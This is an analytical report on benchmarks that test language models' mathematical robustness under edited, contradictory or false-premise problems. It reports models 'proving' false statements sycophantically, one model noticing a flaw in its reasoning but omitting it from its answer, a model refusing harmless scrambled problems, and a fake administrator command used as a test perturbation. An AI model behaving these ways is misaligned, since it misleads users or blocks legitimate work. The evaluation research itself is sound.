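Another way to get an answer key is to check whether several strong models give the same answer. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) does this for newly written problems, using DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5 as solvers and adding manual validation. This method is useful when nobody has a formula for the answer. But it may exclude the hardest problems, on which strong models disagree, and it can't catch a mistake that all of them make.

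Questions that almost every model misses can also help people find wrong keys. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, researchers checked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. They found two wrong keys in an exam with 25 such questions. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions.

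The same check would take little work for the GSM8K variants from Barker and colleagues. GPT-OSS missed 89 of the 732, so at most 89 were missed by all three models. Reading those would probably catch most of the wrong keys, but correcting them could only raise the scores. To find wrong keys that some model's answer had matched, a reviewer would also need to read a random sample of the variants on which the models were marked correct.

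## What happens when an edit changes the method needed or leaves no solution?

The variants in GSM-Symbolic and the automatic pipelines can be solved by the same method as the original problems. A model that has memorized the method but not the answer can solve all of them, as long as its arithmetic is right. To test whether a model checks that a method fits, an evaluator has to edit the problem so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer or so that the problem has no answer.

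### Small edits that defeat the original method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two edited versions of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple edit and a hard edit of each problem. The original method still works after the simple edit but not after the hard one. Both edits change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible. A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers rechecked every problem on which the model o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key.

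In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The question is how likely the three are to be in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit consecutively with the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and followed the original solution.

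The study covered 18 models, including these six.

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Most models lost little accuracy on the simple edits, and the losses came mainly from problems in MATH's training set. MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Its developers had presumably trained it on the original versions of the training problems.

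Accuracy drops on the hard edits partly because of memorization and partly because the edits make the problems harder, which would lower the accuracy of even a model that had memorized nothing. For example, the annotators raised the degree of polynomials or made a number so large that trying every case was impractical.

To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues looked at hard problems that a model failed after solving an easier version. They read 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorized methods caused 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude's. For o1-mini, 40% would account for 8 or 9 points of the 16.5-point gap between the simple and hard edits, but with only 20 errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points.

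Some of these errors are subtle. One original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the hard version asks for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts at the hard version, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer. Models rarely just repeated the original answer, which matched fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits for 15 of the 18 models.

The researchers also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which helped nearly all the models with the simple edits. On the hard edits, the large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their errors but failed a similar number of problems that they had solved without them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the old solution misled the models. That is plausible, but some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem in half its attempts will often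 get it right in one run and wrong in the next.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

An edit can also leave a problem with no solution. Suppose the story about Beth said that she baked four batches of two dozen cookies, and 100 cookies in all. Four batches make 96, so a model should point out the conflict instead of dividing either number by 16.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which edits like this matter a great deal. Entrants receive an olympiad problem that a model has solved and must predict, partly from the model's internal activity, whether the solution is robust. To establish the correct labels, the organizers rewrite each problem and test the model again.

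The rewrites fall into seven families. Five of them rephrase the text, rename the variables, change the setting, add irrelevant information or add typos. In the sixth, experts use mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions to make the problem trickier without changing its answer. The seventh leaves the problem with no solution.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break*, who entered the challenge, give the labeling rule and confirm that it fits all 82 published cases. Let a₀ be the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the original, and let a_φ be its accuracy on rewrites from family φ. Only problems with a₀ = 1 receive a label. The largest drop is

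Δ = max over φ of (a₀ − a_φ).

The solution is labeled robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. It gets no label if Δ falls between those values.

In the organizers' sample of olympiad problems, adding a contradiction was most often the decisive rewrite, in 43% of cases across eight systems. Surface changes were decisive in 10% of cases or less. These shares come from only seven problems, so they could easily change with a larger sample. On MATH problems, moving the problem to a different setting mattered most, lowering one DeepSeek model's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points on 86% of the problems it had solved.

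Ishraq and colleagues then tested two small models on 164 competition problems that Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had made contradictory for *ReliableMath*. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the answer to the original problem in 44%. Qwen3.5-4B used up its 16,000-token budget in 79% of attempts. Its result is harder to interpret than Skywork's, because the organizers allow up to 100,000 tokens and the model might have reached a conclusion with a larger budget.

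The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website describes a spurious model as one with a verified "reliance on at least one spurious pattern". Failing to notice a contradiction in an edited problem is weak evidence of such reliance, because a model could solve the original by sound reasoning, in any wording, and still never check whether the premises are consistent.

### Why the largest drop exaggerates

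The rule also produces too many "spurious" labels because it uses the largest of several noisy drops. Each accuracy comes from a limited number of attempts, so by chance some drops will look larger than they are and others smaller. Taking the maximum favors the ones that look too large. If E stands for the average over many repetitions of the experiment, then

E[max(a₀ − a_φ)] ≥ max E[a₀ − a_φ].

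The size of the effect depends on the number of attempts. The example accuracies that Štefánik and colleagues published are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per version. Suppose rewriting makes no difference, so a model has the same chance of handling the original and every rewrite correctly. If it gets all ten attempts at the original right, the problem qualifies for a label. The label is "spurious" if the model gets seven or fewer right in any family, and "robust" if it gets at least nine right in every family. The table gives the chances, assuming independent attempts.

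| True accuracy on every version | Spurious, one family tested | Spurious, seven families tested | Robust, seven families tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 8% | 53% |
| 90% | 7% | 40% | 12% |
| 80% | 32% | 93% | 0.1% |

At a true accuracy of 90%, more than three quarters of the labeled solutions would be called "spurious" even if the rewrites had no effect. Requiring a perfect score on the original makes this worse because of regression to the mean, which also inflated the accuracy drops for automatically generated variants.

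Random errors of this kind can't be the full explanation. Ishraq and colleagues found that when two of the four small models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. Labels that depended only on luck would often have disagreed.

However, a problem's difficulty could produce both the agreement and the exaggerated drops. On a hard problem, every model's true accuracy is probably below 100%, so every model could show a large drop by chance. The entry from Ishraq and colleagues predicts robustness from an estimate of how long a model would reason about the problem, and it was right on 28 of 34 labeled cases. We'd expect this if models are more fragile on hard problems, but also if hard problems just give noisier scores. A faulty rewrite could also cause agreement by lowering every model's accuracy.

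A simple remedy is to retest the family with the largest drop, using new attempts. In the example with 90% accuracy, the second test would show a drop of at least 0.25 only 7% of the time, which would cut the false "spurious" labels from 40% to about 3%. The original plan for the challenge was also less prone to this bias, because it counted a solution as fragile only if the model failed most of the rewrites.

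### Asking for proofs of false statements

A model given a contradictory problem might reasonably guess which of the conflicting premises the writer meant. A false statement avoids this ambiguity. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) asked models to prove 501 false statements based on problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini, given the correct solutions, wrote the false versions. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then revised them and removed those that were meaningless or too easy to spot. A second reviewer checked 100 of the statements and found only one that might be true.

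Many of the edits change a number. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with given corners. The edited version asks the model to show the false claim that the difference is 40. Other edits reverse a property or ask for a counterexample that doesn't exist.

The table gives the share of false statements for which a model offered a proof, and the share of the original problems it solved.

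| Model | "Proved" the false statement | Solved the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 64.7% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 48.7% |

Mathematical ability explains some of these failures. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.2% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, but 20.8% when it could. Ability alone doesn't prevent such failures, since DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 57.3% of the false statements even when it had solved the original.

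Petrov and colleagues call the behavior sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with a user's mistaken belief. As evidence, they asked Qwen3-4B to disprove each false statement, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. This shows that the model follows instructions, but not that it could identify which statements were false, since it might have tried to disprove true ones just as often. Asking it to disprove the original theorems would show whether it does.

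Newer models do much better on a harder version of this test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which takes its false statements from recent research papers. Since August 2026, the statements have been claims that a new paper refutes, such as disproved conjectures. The prompt asks the model to try to prove the claim, and the model may use a computer but not the internet. A response earns 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for correcting the statement without saying so, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or that its proof is incomplete, and 3 for saying that the statement is false.

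A model that always answered that it couldn't prove the statement would score 66.7%. On the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.4%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro (64.3%) and Gemini 4 Argon (54.2%) scored below that baseline. GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and answered in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. In those 91, more than half the total, it missed the error but didn't mislead the user. A right-or-wrong score would count them the same as false proofs.

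BrokenArXiv has the same weakness as the one-way flips in *NumPert*, because a model that rejected every statement would score 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't generally reject what it is given, since it correctly answered 96.5% of the ordinary research questions in a companion test. But those questions ask for an answer instead of a proof, so they don't measure how often it would wrongly reject a true theorem.

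### Poor numeracy, trust in the question or the wording of the prompt?

A model that answers an impossible problem may have failed to detect the conflict in its conditions. It may also have detected the conflict but treated the question as correct, or given a number because the prompt called for one. Researchers can test the last explanation by telling the model that a problem may have no solution.

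Xue and colleagues made 1,102 unsolvable versions of 313 solvable problems by removing a necessary condition or adding a contradictory one. Human experts had rejected about a fifth of the versions that passed the automatic checks, so edits of this kind evidently need human review. The table compares an ordinary prompt with one that allows the model to call a problem unsolvable or decline to answer.

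| Model | Solvable problems answered correctly | Unsolvable problems identified in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% → 73.5% | 0.0% → 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% → 46.0% | 0.1% → 33.5% |
| o3-mini | 66.4% → 71.6% | 0.1% → 29.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.1% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 46.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.0% → 57.5% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

With the ordinary prompt, no model's final answers showed whether it had detected that a problem was unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1 identified 59.8% of the problems as unsolvable in its working but still gave an answer to all of them. A score of zero under such a prompt is therefore not evidence of poor numeracy.

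When DeepSeek-R1 was allowed to decline, its working identified the flaw in 70.8% of the problems and its final answer identified it in 54.9%. In at least 16% of the problems, the model identified the flaw but didn't report it in its final answer. In about 29%, it apparently missed the flaw altogether, and a lack of mathematical skill is most likely in these cases. The experts judged that 632 of the 1,102 flaws could be found only by working through the problem.

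The 7-billion-parameter model hardly improved, but it can decline to answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave the same model a more forceful prompt, which told it to add no assumptions of its own and to answer "I don't know" if information was missing. It declined 21.1% of unanswerable competition problems and 47.7% of unanswerable word problems. They also used different problems, so the prompt's wording may not be the only reason the model declined more often.

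Even with this prompt, the five models that Liu and colleagues tested declined only 16.9% to 54.2% of the unanswerable competition problems. The researchers argue that the models recognized more of these problems as unanswerable than they declined. When the researchers interrupted runs that had gone on until the token limit and asked for an immediate answer, more than half could produce a correct "I don't know". This probably overstates the models' ability to recognize such problems, because a long run can be interrupted at many points and a model may answer "I don't know" at one of them by chance. Liu and colleagues recognized this weakness and also asked the models to explain the flaw in each problem. The models often did so correctly, but the request reveals that a flaw exists.

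Other results suggest more directly that models tend to assume a question is valid. Ishraq and colleagues inserted contradictions into 177 olympiad problems that Qwen3.5-4B had solved twice, and allowed it to decline to answer. It detected about a third of the contradictions. It detected 22.9% in the fifth of the problems whose text was most familiar to it, as measured by the probability it assigned to the words, and 38.9% in the least familiar fifth. Models may check familiar problems less carefully, although the link between familiarity and detection was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, among problems of similar length.

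Training may create the habit. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason made them 24% less likely on average to decline unanswerable questions, even in mathematics. A model that practices only on solvable problems gains nothing from questioning them. Adding unsolvable problems seems to help, but not always by much. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* that strict training on reliability damaged a model's abilities when the training data lacked unsolvable problems, but improved its robustness when they were included. When Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of which 90% dealt with false statements, its rate of false proofs fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. Telling a model to check the statement first lowered the rate more, to 43.7% for Qwen3-4B and by 34.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

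The type of flaw also affects how models respond. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six recent models tax calculations with missing or conflicting facts. When a fact was missing, the models gave the answer to the original case less than 2% of the time, but they often failed to decline when two facts conflicted. A model can still complete a calculation with conflicting facts if it ignores one of them, but it can't if a number it needs is missing. In Beth's story, a solver can't calculate the total without knowing how many cookies are in a batch, but it can divide 96 by 16 without using the conflicting figure of 100.

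Permission to decline can also make models refuse problems that do have solutions. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated ReliableMath into French and Greek and found that a prompt giving this permission sharply raised the detection of unsolvable problems in all six models. Gemma 4 and two Qwen3 models had similar detection rates in the three languages, but false refusals were more common in French and Greek than in English. Versions of Llama adapted to French or Greek detected more unsolvable problems in that language but also wrongly refused more solvable ones. As with flipped statements, the rise in detection alone can't show whether a model is better at spotting contradictions or more willing to refuse.

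## Does the gap between original and edited items close as models get stronger?

In most studies so far, stronger models lost fewer points than weaker ones on edited items. In GSM-Symbolic, Phi-2 lost 11.6 points and GPT-4o almost none. Part of this trend may be a ceiling effect. If even the edited items are easy for a model, both of its scores are near 100% and the gap between them has to be small. Whether the gap is really closing depends on how researchers measure it and on the kind of edit.

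### Three ways to measure one drop

GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark, applies eight kinds of edit to GSM8K problems. *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026) quotes its original accuracies, and the last three columns below are calculated from them. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

| Model | GSM8K → GSM-Plus | Drop in points | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
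|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.42% → 8.12% | 5.3 | 39% | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.71% → 40.04% | 16.7 | 29% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.62% → 61.19% | 12.4 | 17% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 93.25% → 85.58% | 7.7 | 8% | 0.43 |

The weakest model loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy on the edited items, because it scored only 13% on the originals. The relative drop in accuracy shrinks steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. The odds ratio does not improve with model strength, and GPT-4's error rate more than doubles, from 6.75% on the original items to 14.42% on the edited ones.

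The odds ratio can also mislead when accuracy is near 100%, because a few faulty items, like those in SVAMP, can double a strong model's errors. The GSM-Plus figures therefore don't establish that GPT-4 was more fragile than LLaMA-2-7B, only that a smaller drop in points isn't enough to call a model more robust.

Translated problems provide better evidence of a gap that closes. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) produced the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates in 15 languages, adapting names, currencies and units but keeping the solution method. They tested only open-weight models and analyzed the log-odds of a correct answer, so that differences wouldn't automatically shrink as accuracy approached 100%. The gap between languages with a lot of text on the web and languages with little was smaller for larger models, and smaller still when models reasoned before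 answering. Neither size nor reasoning helped much with languages whose grammar is very different from English grammar.

### Does consistency come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness develops on its own once models master a task. They tested nine open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and phi-4, on 100 items from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. BoolQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and RewardBench were in between.

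Each item appeared in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two settings for randomness in the model's output. None of these changes the correct answer. If D is the set of items, then

output consistency = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[all 24 answers to the item are the same].

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

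The relation between accuracy and consistency is partly arithmetic. An item with inconsistent answers has at least one wrong answer among its 24, so if p is the average accuracy over all versions, the share of inconsistent items can't exceed 24 × (1 − p). At 99.5% accuracy, at least 88% of items must be consistent. At 97%, the guaranteed minimum is only 28%, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the high consistency on IMDB.

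Ashury-Tahan and colleagues instead calculate how often all 24 answers would be right if each were right independently of the others. At 97% accuracy, this would happen about 48% of the time. The models were far more consistent than this, which the researchers take as evidence of robustness beyond what high accuracy would produce by chance.

But the calculation treats every item as equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 94 of 100 reviews right and guesses on the other six. Its accuracy is 97% and its consistency about 94%, simply because its errors fall on a few hard items. A model would beat the baseline this way on any test that mixes easy and hard items.

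The measure also gives credit for consistent mistakes, so a model that always answered True would score 100%. Something similar happens in ToRR, a collection of table-reasoning tests that the paper uses as further evidence. ToRR measures robustness by how little an item's score varies. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 4% of the items in FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, but had the highest robustness of 14 models (0.63). The correlation between accuracy and robustness on FinQA is about −0.1 across all 14 models, but about 0.6 when Llama 3.1 8B is excluded.

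Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mathematical errors into partial solutions that models had to continue. The errors lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 98% to 73% and GPT-5.2's from 99% to 92%.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) reports a comparable case outside numerical reasoning, on multi-step tasks that use software tools. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one benchmark before the researchers altered the tasks, but Qwen's score then fell almost three times as much as Hunyuan's. The comparison used only 25 tasks, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

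Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it should improve along with accuracy. That may be reasonable for changes in phrasing on easy tasks, but it doesn't apply to label-flipping probes or variants with new numbers, where repeating the original answer is wrong.

### Scrambled competition problems

Models that score high on the original problems can still lose accuracy when the edits are heavier. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 14 transformations to the AIME 2024 problems. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters in each word, some interleave two problems, and others write the text in a zigzag through a grid. The prompt explains how to undo the transformation. One transformation leaves the problem intact but puts many other solved problems before it. None of the transformations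 changes the numbers or the answers.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 55% |

Claude's result depends on counting refusals as wrong answers. Golikov and colleagues attribute its drop to refusals rather than failed reasoning, since it declined most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

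Claude's 41.7% counts refusals as failures, which makes sense for measuring how often a user gets a correct answer. But a refusal doesn't show whether Claude can solve the problem, so the 41.7% can't be compared with Qwen's 47% as a measure of ability. It would be more useful to report the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered prompts separately, though that accuracy could still mislead if Claude refused the hardest transformations most often.

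The tests limited each response to 32,000 tokens, which probably exaggerates some of the other drops. When the problem ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so many of its attempts may have hit the limit.

Much of the difficulty also lies in reading the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% when the text snaked across the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked down the columns, although the mathematics was identical. Commercial models are better than open-weight models at this kind of decoding, but that is weak evidence of a difference in numeracy. The commercial models are probably also much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that open weights make a model fragile.

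GPT-5.4 did much worse with ordinary typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered its thinking mode's scores by 14.7 points on average, the largest drop of any frontier configuration in the study, and GSM8K scores fell the most of the tasks tested. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the model more fragile. Once a model has identified the reversal rule, it can restore the scrambled AIME problems exactly, but it may have to guess what a mistyped word was.

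### Grade-school problems under graded edits

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reuses the 100 GSM8K problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. A language model edited each problem in seven ways, mostly at five strengths. Automatic checks removed about a fifth of the edited versions, leaving 4,473 tests. The first row below gives accuracy on the original problems, and the other rows give weighted accuracy, with heavier edits counting more.

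| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| New formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding with related material | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
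| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Problem made unanswerable | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Golsefid counts a model as collapsed at the first level of an edit where its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the original items. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed on the first five kinds of edit. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding. Phi4-mini collapsed at the second level of noise. All four models collapsed on conflicting instructions and on unanswerable problems.

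The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion that the model use another operation to a fake command from an administrator. A model that obeys one of them has misjudged whose instructions to follow, which isn't a failure of numerical reasoning.

Results on the unanswerable problems varied widely with the reason a problem had no answer. The models identified 92% to 95% of the problems that lacked essential information as unanswerable. When the premise was impossible, the three commercial models identified only 7% to 8%, and o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o mini. Phi4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, identified 47%.

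The prompt asked for a final number, which can discourage a model from objecting, but this can't be the whole explanation because the models still objected under the same prompt when information was missing. The tax calculations in the previous section showed a similar contrast between missing and conflicting facts. The scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o mini graded all the answers to unanswerable problems, including its own.

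This is good evidence that a model can handle changes in presentation and still fail to question a premise. It doesn't show whether the problem persists in the newest models, because all four models tested date from 2024 or 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 86.3% on BrokenArXiv, which uses false research claims, suggests progress since then. Golsefid's answer-preserving edits also keep every original number, so they don't test whether a model can recalculate with new ones.

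### The newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 on GSM-Symbolic, GSM-Plus, MATH-Perturb or flipped claims like those of Aarnes and Setty. GPT-5.4 Pro is the newest model with results on those flipped claims, and like GPT-5, it missed most of the added minus signs and masked figures.

Enevoldsen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on GSM-Symbolic problems to find bad templates, and reviewed by hand every template on which it made an error. One question asked how much more likely one die result was than another, which could be answered as either a ratio or a difference of 25 percentage points.

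Arithmetic may matter less for newer models than it did for the small ones that Długosz and colleagues tested. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that having the model write a program for each GSM-Symbolic problem gave the least robust results of the methods compared. The paper attributes this to the model already handling grade-school arithmetic reliably, so that writing a program helped little.

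*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest substitute for the missing tests. It has 136 families of four similar questions, each made up of an original and three variants. The questions are meant to be easy for people, and more than half include an image. Models attempted each question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

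| Model | Single attempts | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematical and algorithmic families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

A model with an independent 98% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only 72% of the time, even if the four questions were identical, so the difference between the first two columns is not caused by editing. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than 72% because it tends to fail the same few questions every time.

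The gap between originals and their edited variants nearly vanishes among the top 12 models. For each of them, the share of questions solved in all four attempts differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between the two groups. One reason may be that the originals were newly written, so training data gave no model an advantage on them. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question, whether original or variant, only if at least one earlier model had failed it, which makes the two groups similar in difficulty but harder for models than ordinary easy questions.

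Individual edits can still matter when the average gap is near zero. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions in the family had 11 wrong answers in total. A language model that classified the errors attributed about 8% of wrong answers across the whole test to solving the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise.

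The best models' results on the 40 mathematical and algorithmic families are encouraging, but only eight of those families are about arithmetic or quantities. The others involve tasks such as sorting lists and reversing strings. Scores also depend heavily on how long a model reasons. Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% at its low-effort setting, so users who choose that faster setting get much less reliable answers.

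Kelly and colleagues also count refusals as failures, but they report them separately. If every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error counted as correct, Claude Fable 5.2's overall score would rise only from 73.7% to 76.9%.

### Hard new problems and easy edited ones

AFP reported in July 2026 that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new, so this is strong evidence that such systems do more than repeat memorized answers. It also makes it implausible that such a system would fail an edited grade-school problem because it couldn't work out the method.

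An Olympiad result is weak evidence about how often a system makes mistakes on easy items. An Olympiad has six problems, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% (at the 95% confidence level). A company that checks thousands of figures a day needs to know whether the error rate is one in 100 or one in 10,000. Measuring that takes thousands of easy items.

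Olympiads also don't test some abilities that edited items do, such as noticing a false premise, because Olympiad problems are carefully checked and have solutions. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" more than half of the false statements in BrokenMath even when it could solve the original problems. A stronger system could do the same and still get a perfect Olympiad score.

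## How should a numeracy evaluation be built so that it is hard to game?

A company that uses a model to check its accounts needs to know how often the model misses wrong figures and how often it flags correct ones. A published score may not show either rate, because developers can often raise a score without improving the model's numeracy. An evaluator can make this harder by building the test from small tables and making several versions of each, so that a claim that is true of one version is false of another.

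### Two claims and three tables

Here is a table for an invented company, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412 | 463 |
| Cost of sales | 268 | 301 |
| Research spending | 37 | 41 |
| Interest paid | (blank) | 11 |

Gross profit is revenue minus cost of sales, so it rose by $18 million, from $144 million to $162 million. The evaluator writes one claim with this $18 million figure and another with $23 million, then makes two more versions of the table. In one version, the 2025 cost of sales is 296, which makes the rise $23 million. In the other, the 2024 cost of sales is blank and the interest figure is filled in.

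| Claim | Original table | 2025 cost of sales is 296 | 2024 cost of sales is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit rose by $18 million | True | False | Cannot be determined |
| Gross profit rose by $23 million | False | True | Cannot be determined |

Each claim also appears with its figure written out in full, as $18,000,000 or $23,000,000. This gives a contrast set of 12 items, four with each label.

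Because labels are flipped in both directions, a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. A program that flagged everything would be 97.8% accurate on the full collection from Panda, but here it would get only a third of the items right.

A model also can't guess the label from a claim's wording, because each claim appears equally often with each label. The blank cell for interest means a model can't rely on any blank as a sign that the claim can't be checked. Some sets should include claims about interest or research spending, so that a blank under cost of sales doesn't always matter.

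Writing the same number in a second notation doesn't change the correct label. If a model accepts "$18 million" but rejects "$18,000,000", it has trouble with notation, and its errors on flipped claims in that notation are weak evidence of whether it can subtract.

The third label avoids the dispute over masked claims in *NumPert*. Panda similarly relabels 119 altered accounts "not enough information" because the model's input omits the line with the error.

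A model can still guess between True and False. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason in IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 altered Olympiad problems presented in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They changed one problem from asking whether a whole number with a certain property exists to asking for the smallest such number. An evaluator who needs True and False can ask the model to give the correct figure whenever it answers False. A lucky guess of False would then rarely earn full credit.

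### Edits that don't give themselves away

In Panda's main test, many of the altered figures were easy to spot without any arithmetic. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes cited the unusual decimals as its reason for flagging an error. It initially caught more errors than Qwen 3 235B, but after Panda rounded the altered figures, it caught fewer (79.0% against 83.9%). A difference in format between the altered and original figures can therefore change how models rank as well as their scores.

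In the example, both claims have two-digit figures and both versions of the 2025 cost have three digits. Matching the size of the numbers also keeps the arithmetic about equally hard, which avoids the problem that Długosz and colleagues found in GSM-Symbolic.

The evaluator also has to say how much rounding error to allow. Each of the four figures behind the gross profit claim could be off by up to half a million dollars, so the real rise could be from about $16 million to $20 million. A claim of $19 million would be debatable, but $23 million is wrong however the figures were rounded. The prompt should tell the model to accept differences of up to $2 million, and every false claim should differ from the calculated rise by more than that.

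The prompt should ask whether the figure agrees with the table, not whether the error matters. Under guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Panda cites, a percentage alone is not enough to decide whether an error in company accounts is important. A model that accepts a figure 3% too high may therefore have noticed the difference but applied a looser standard.

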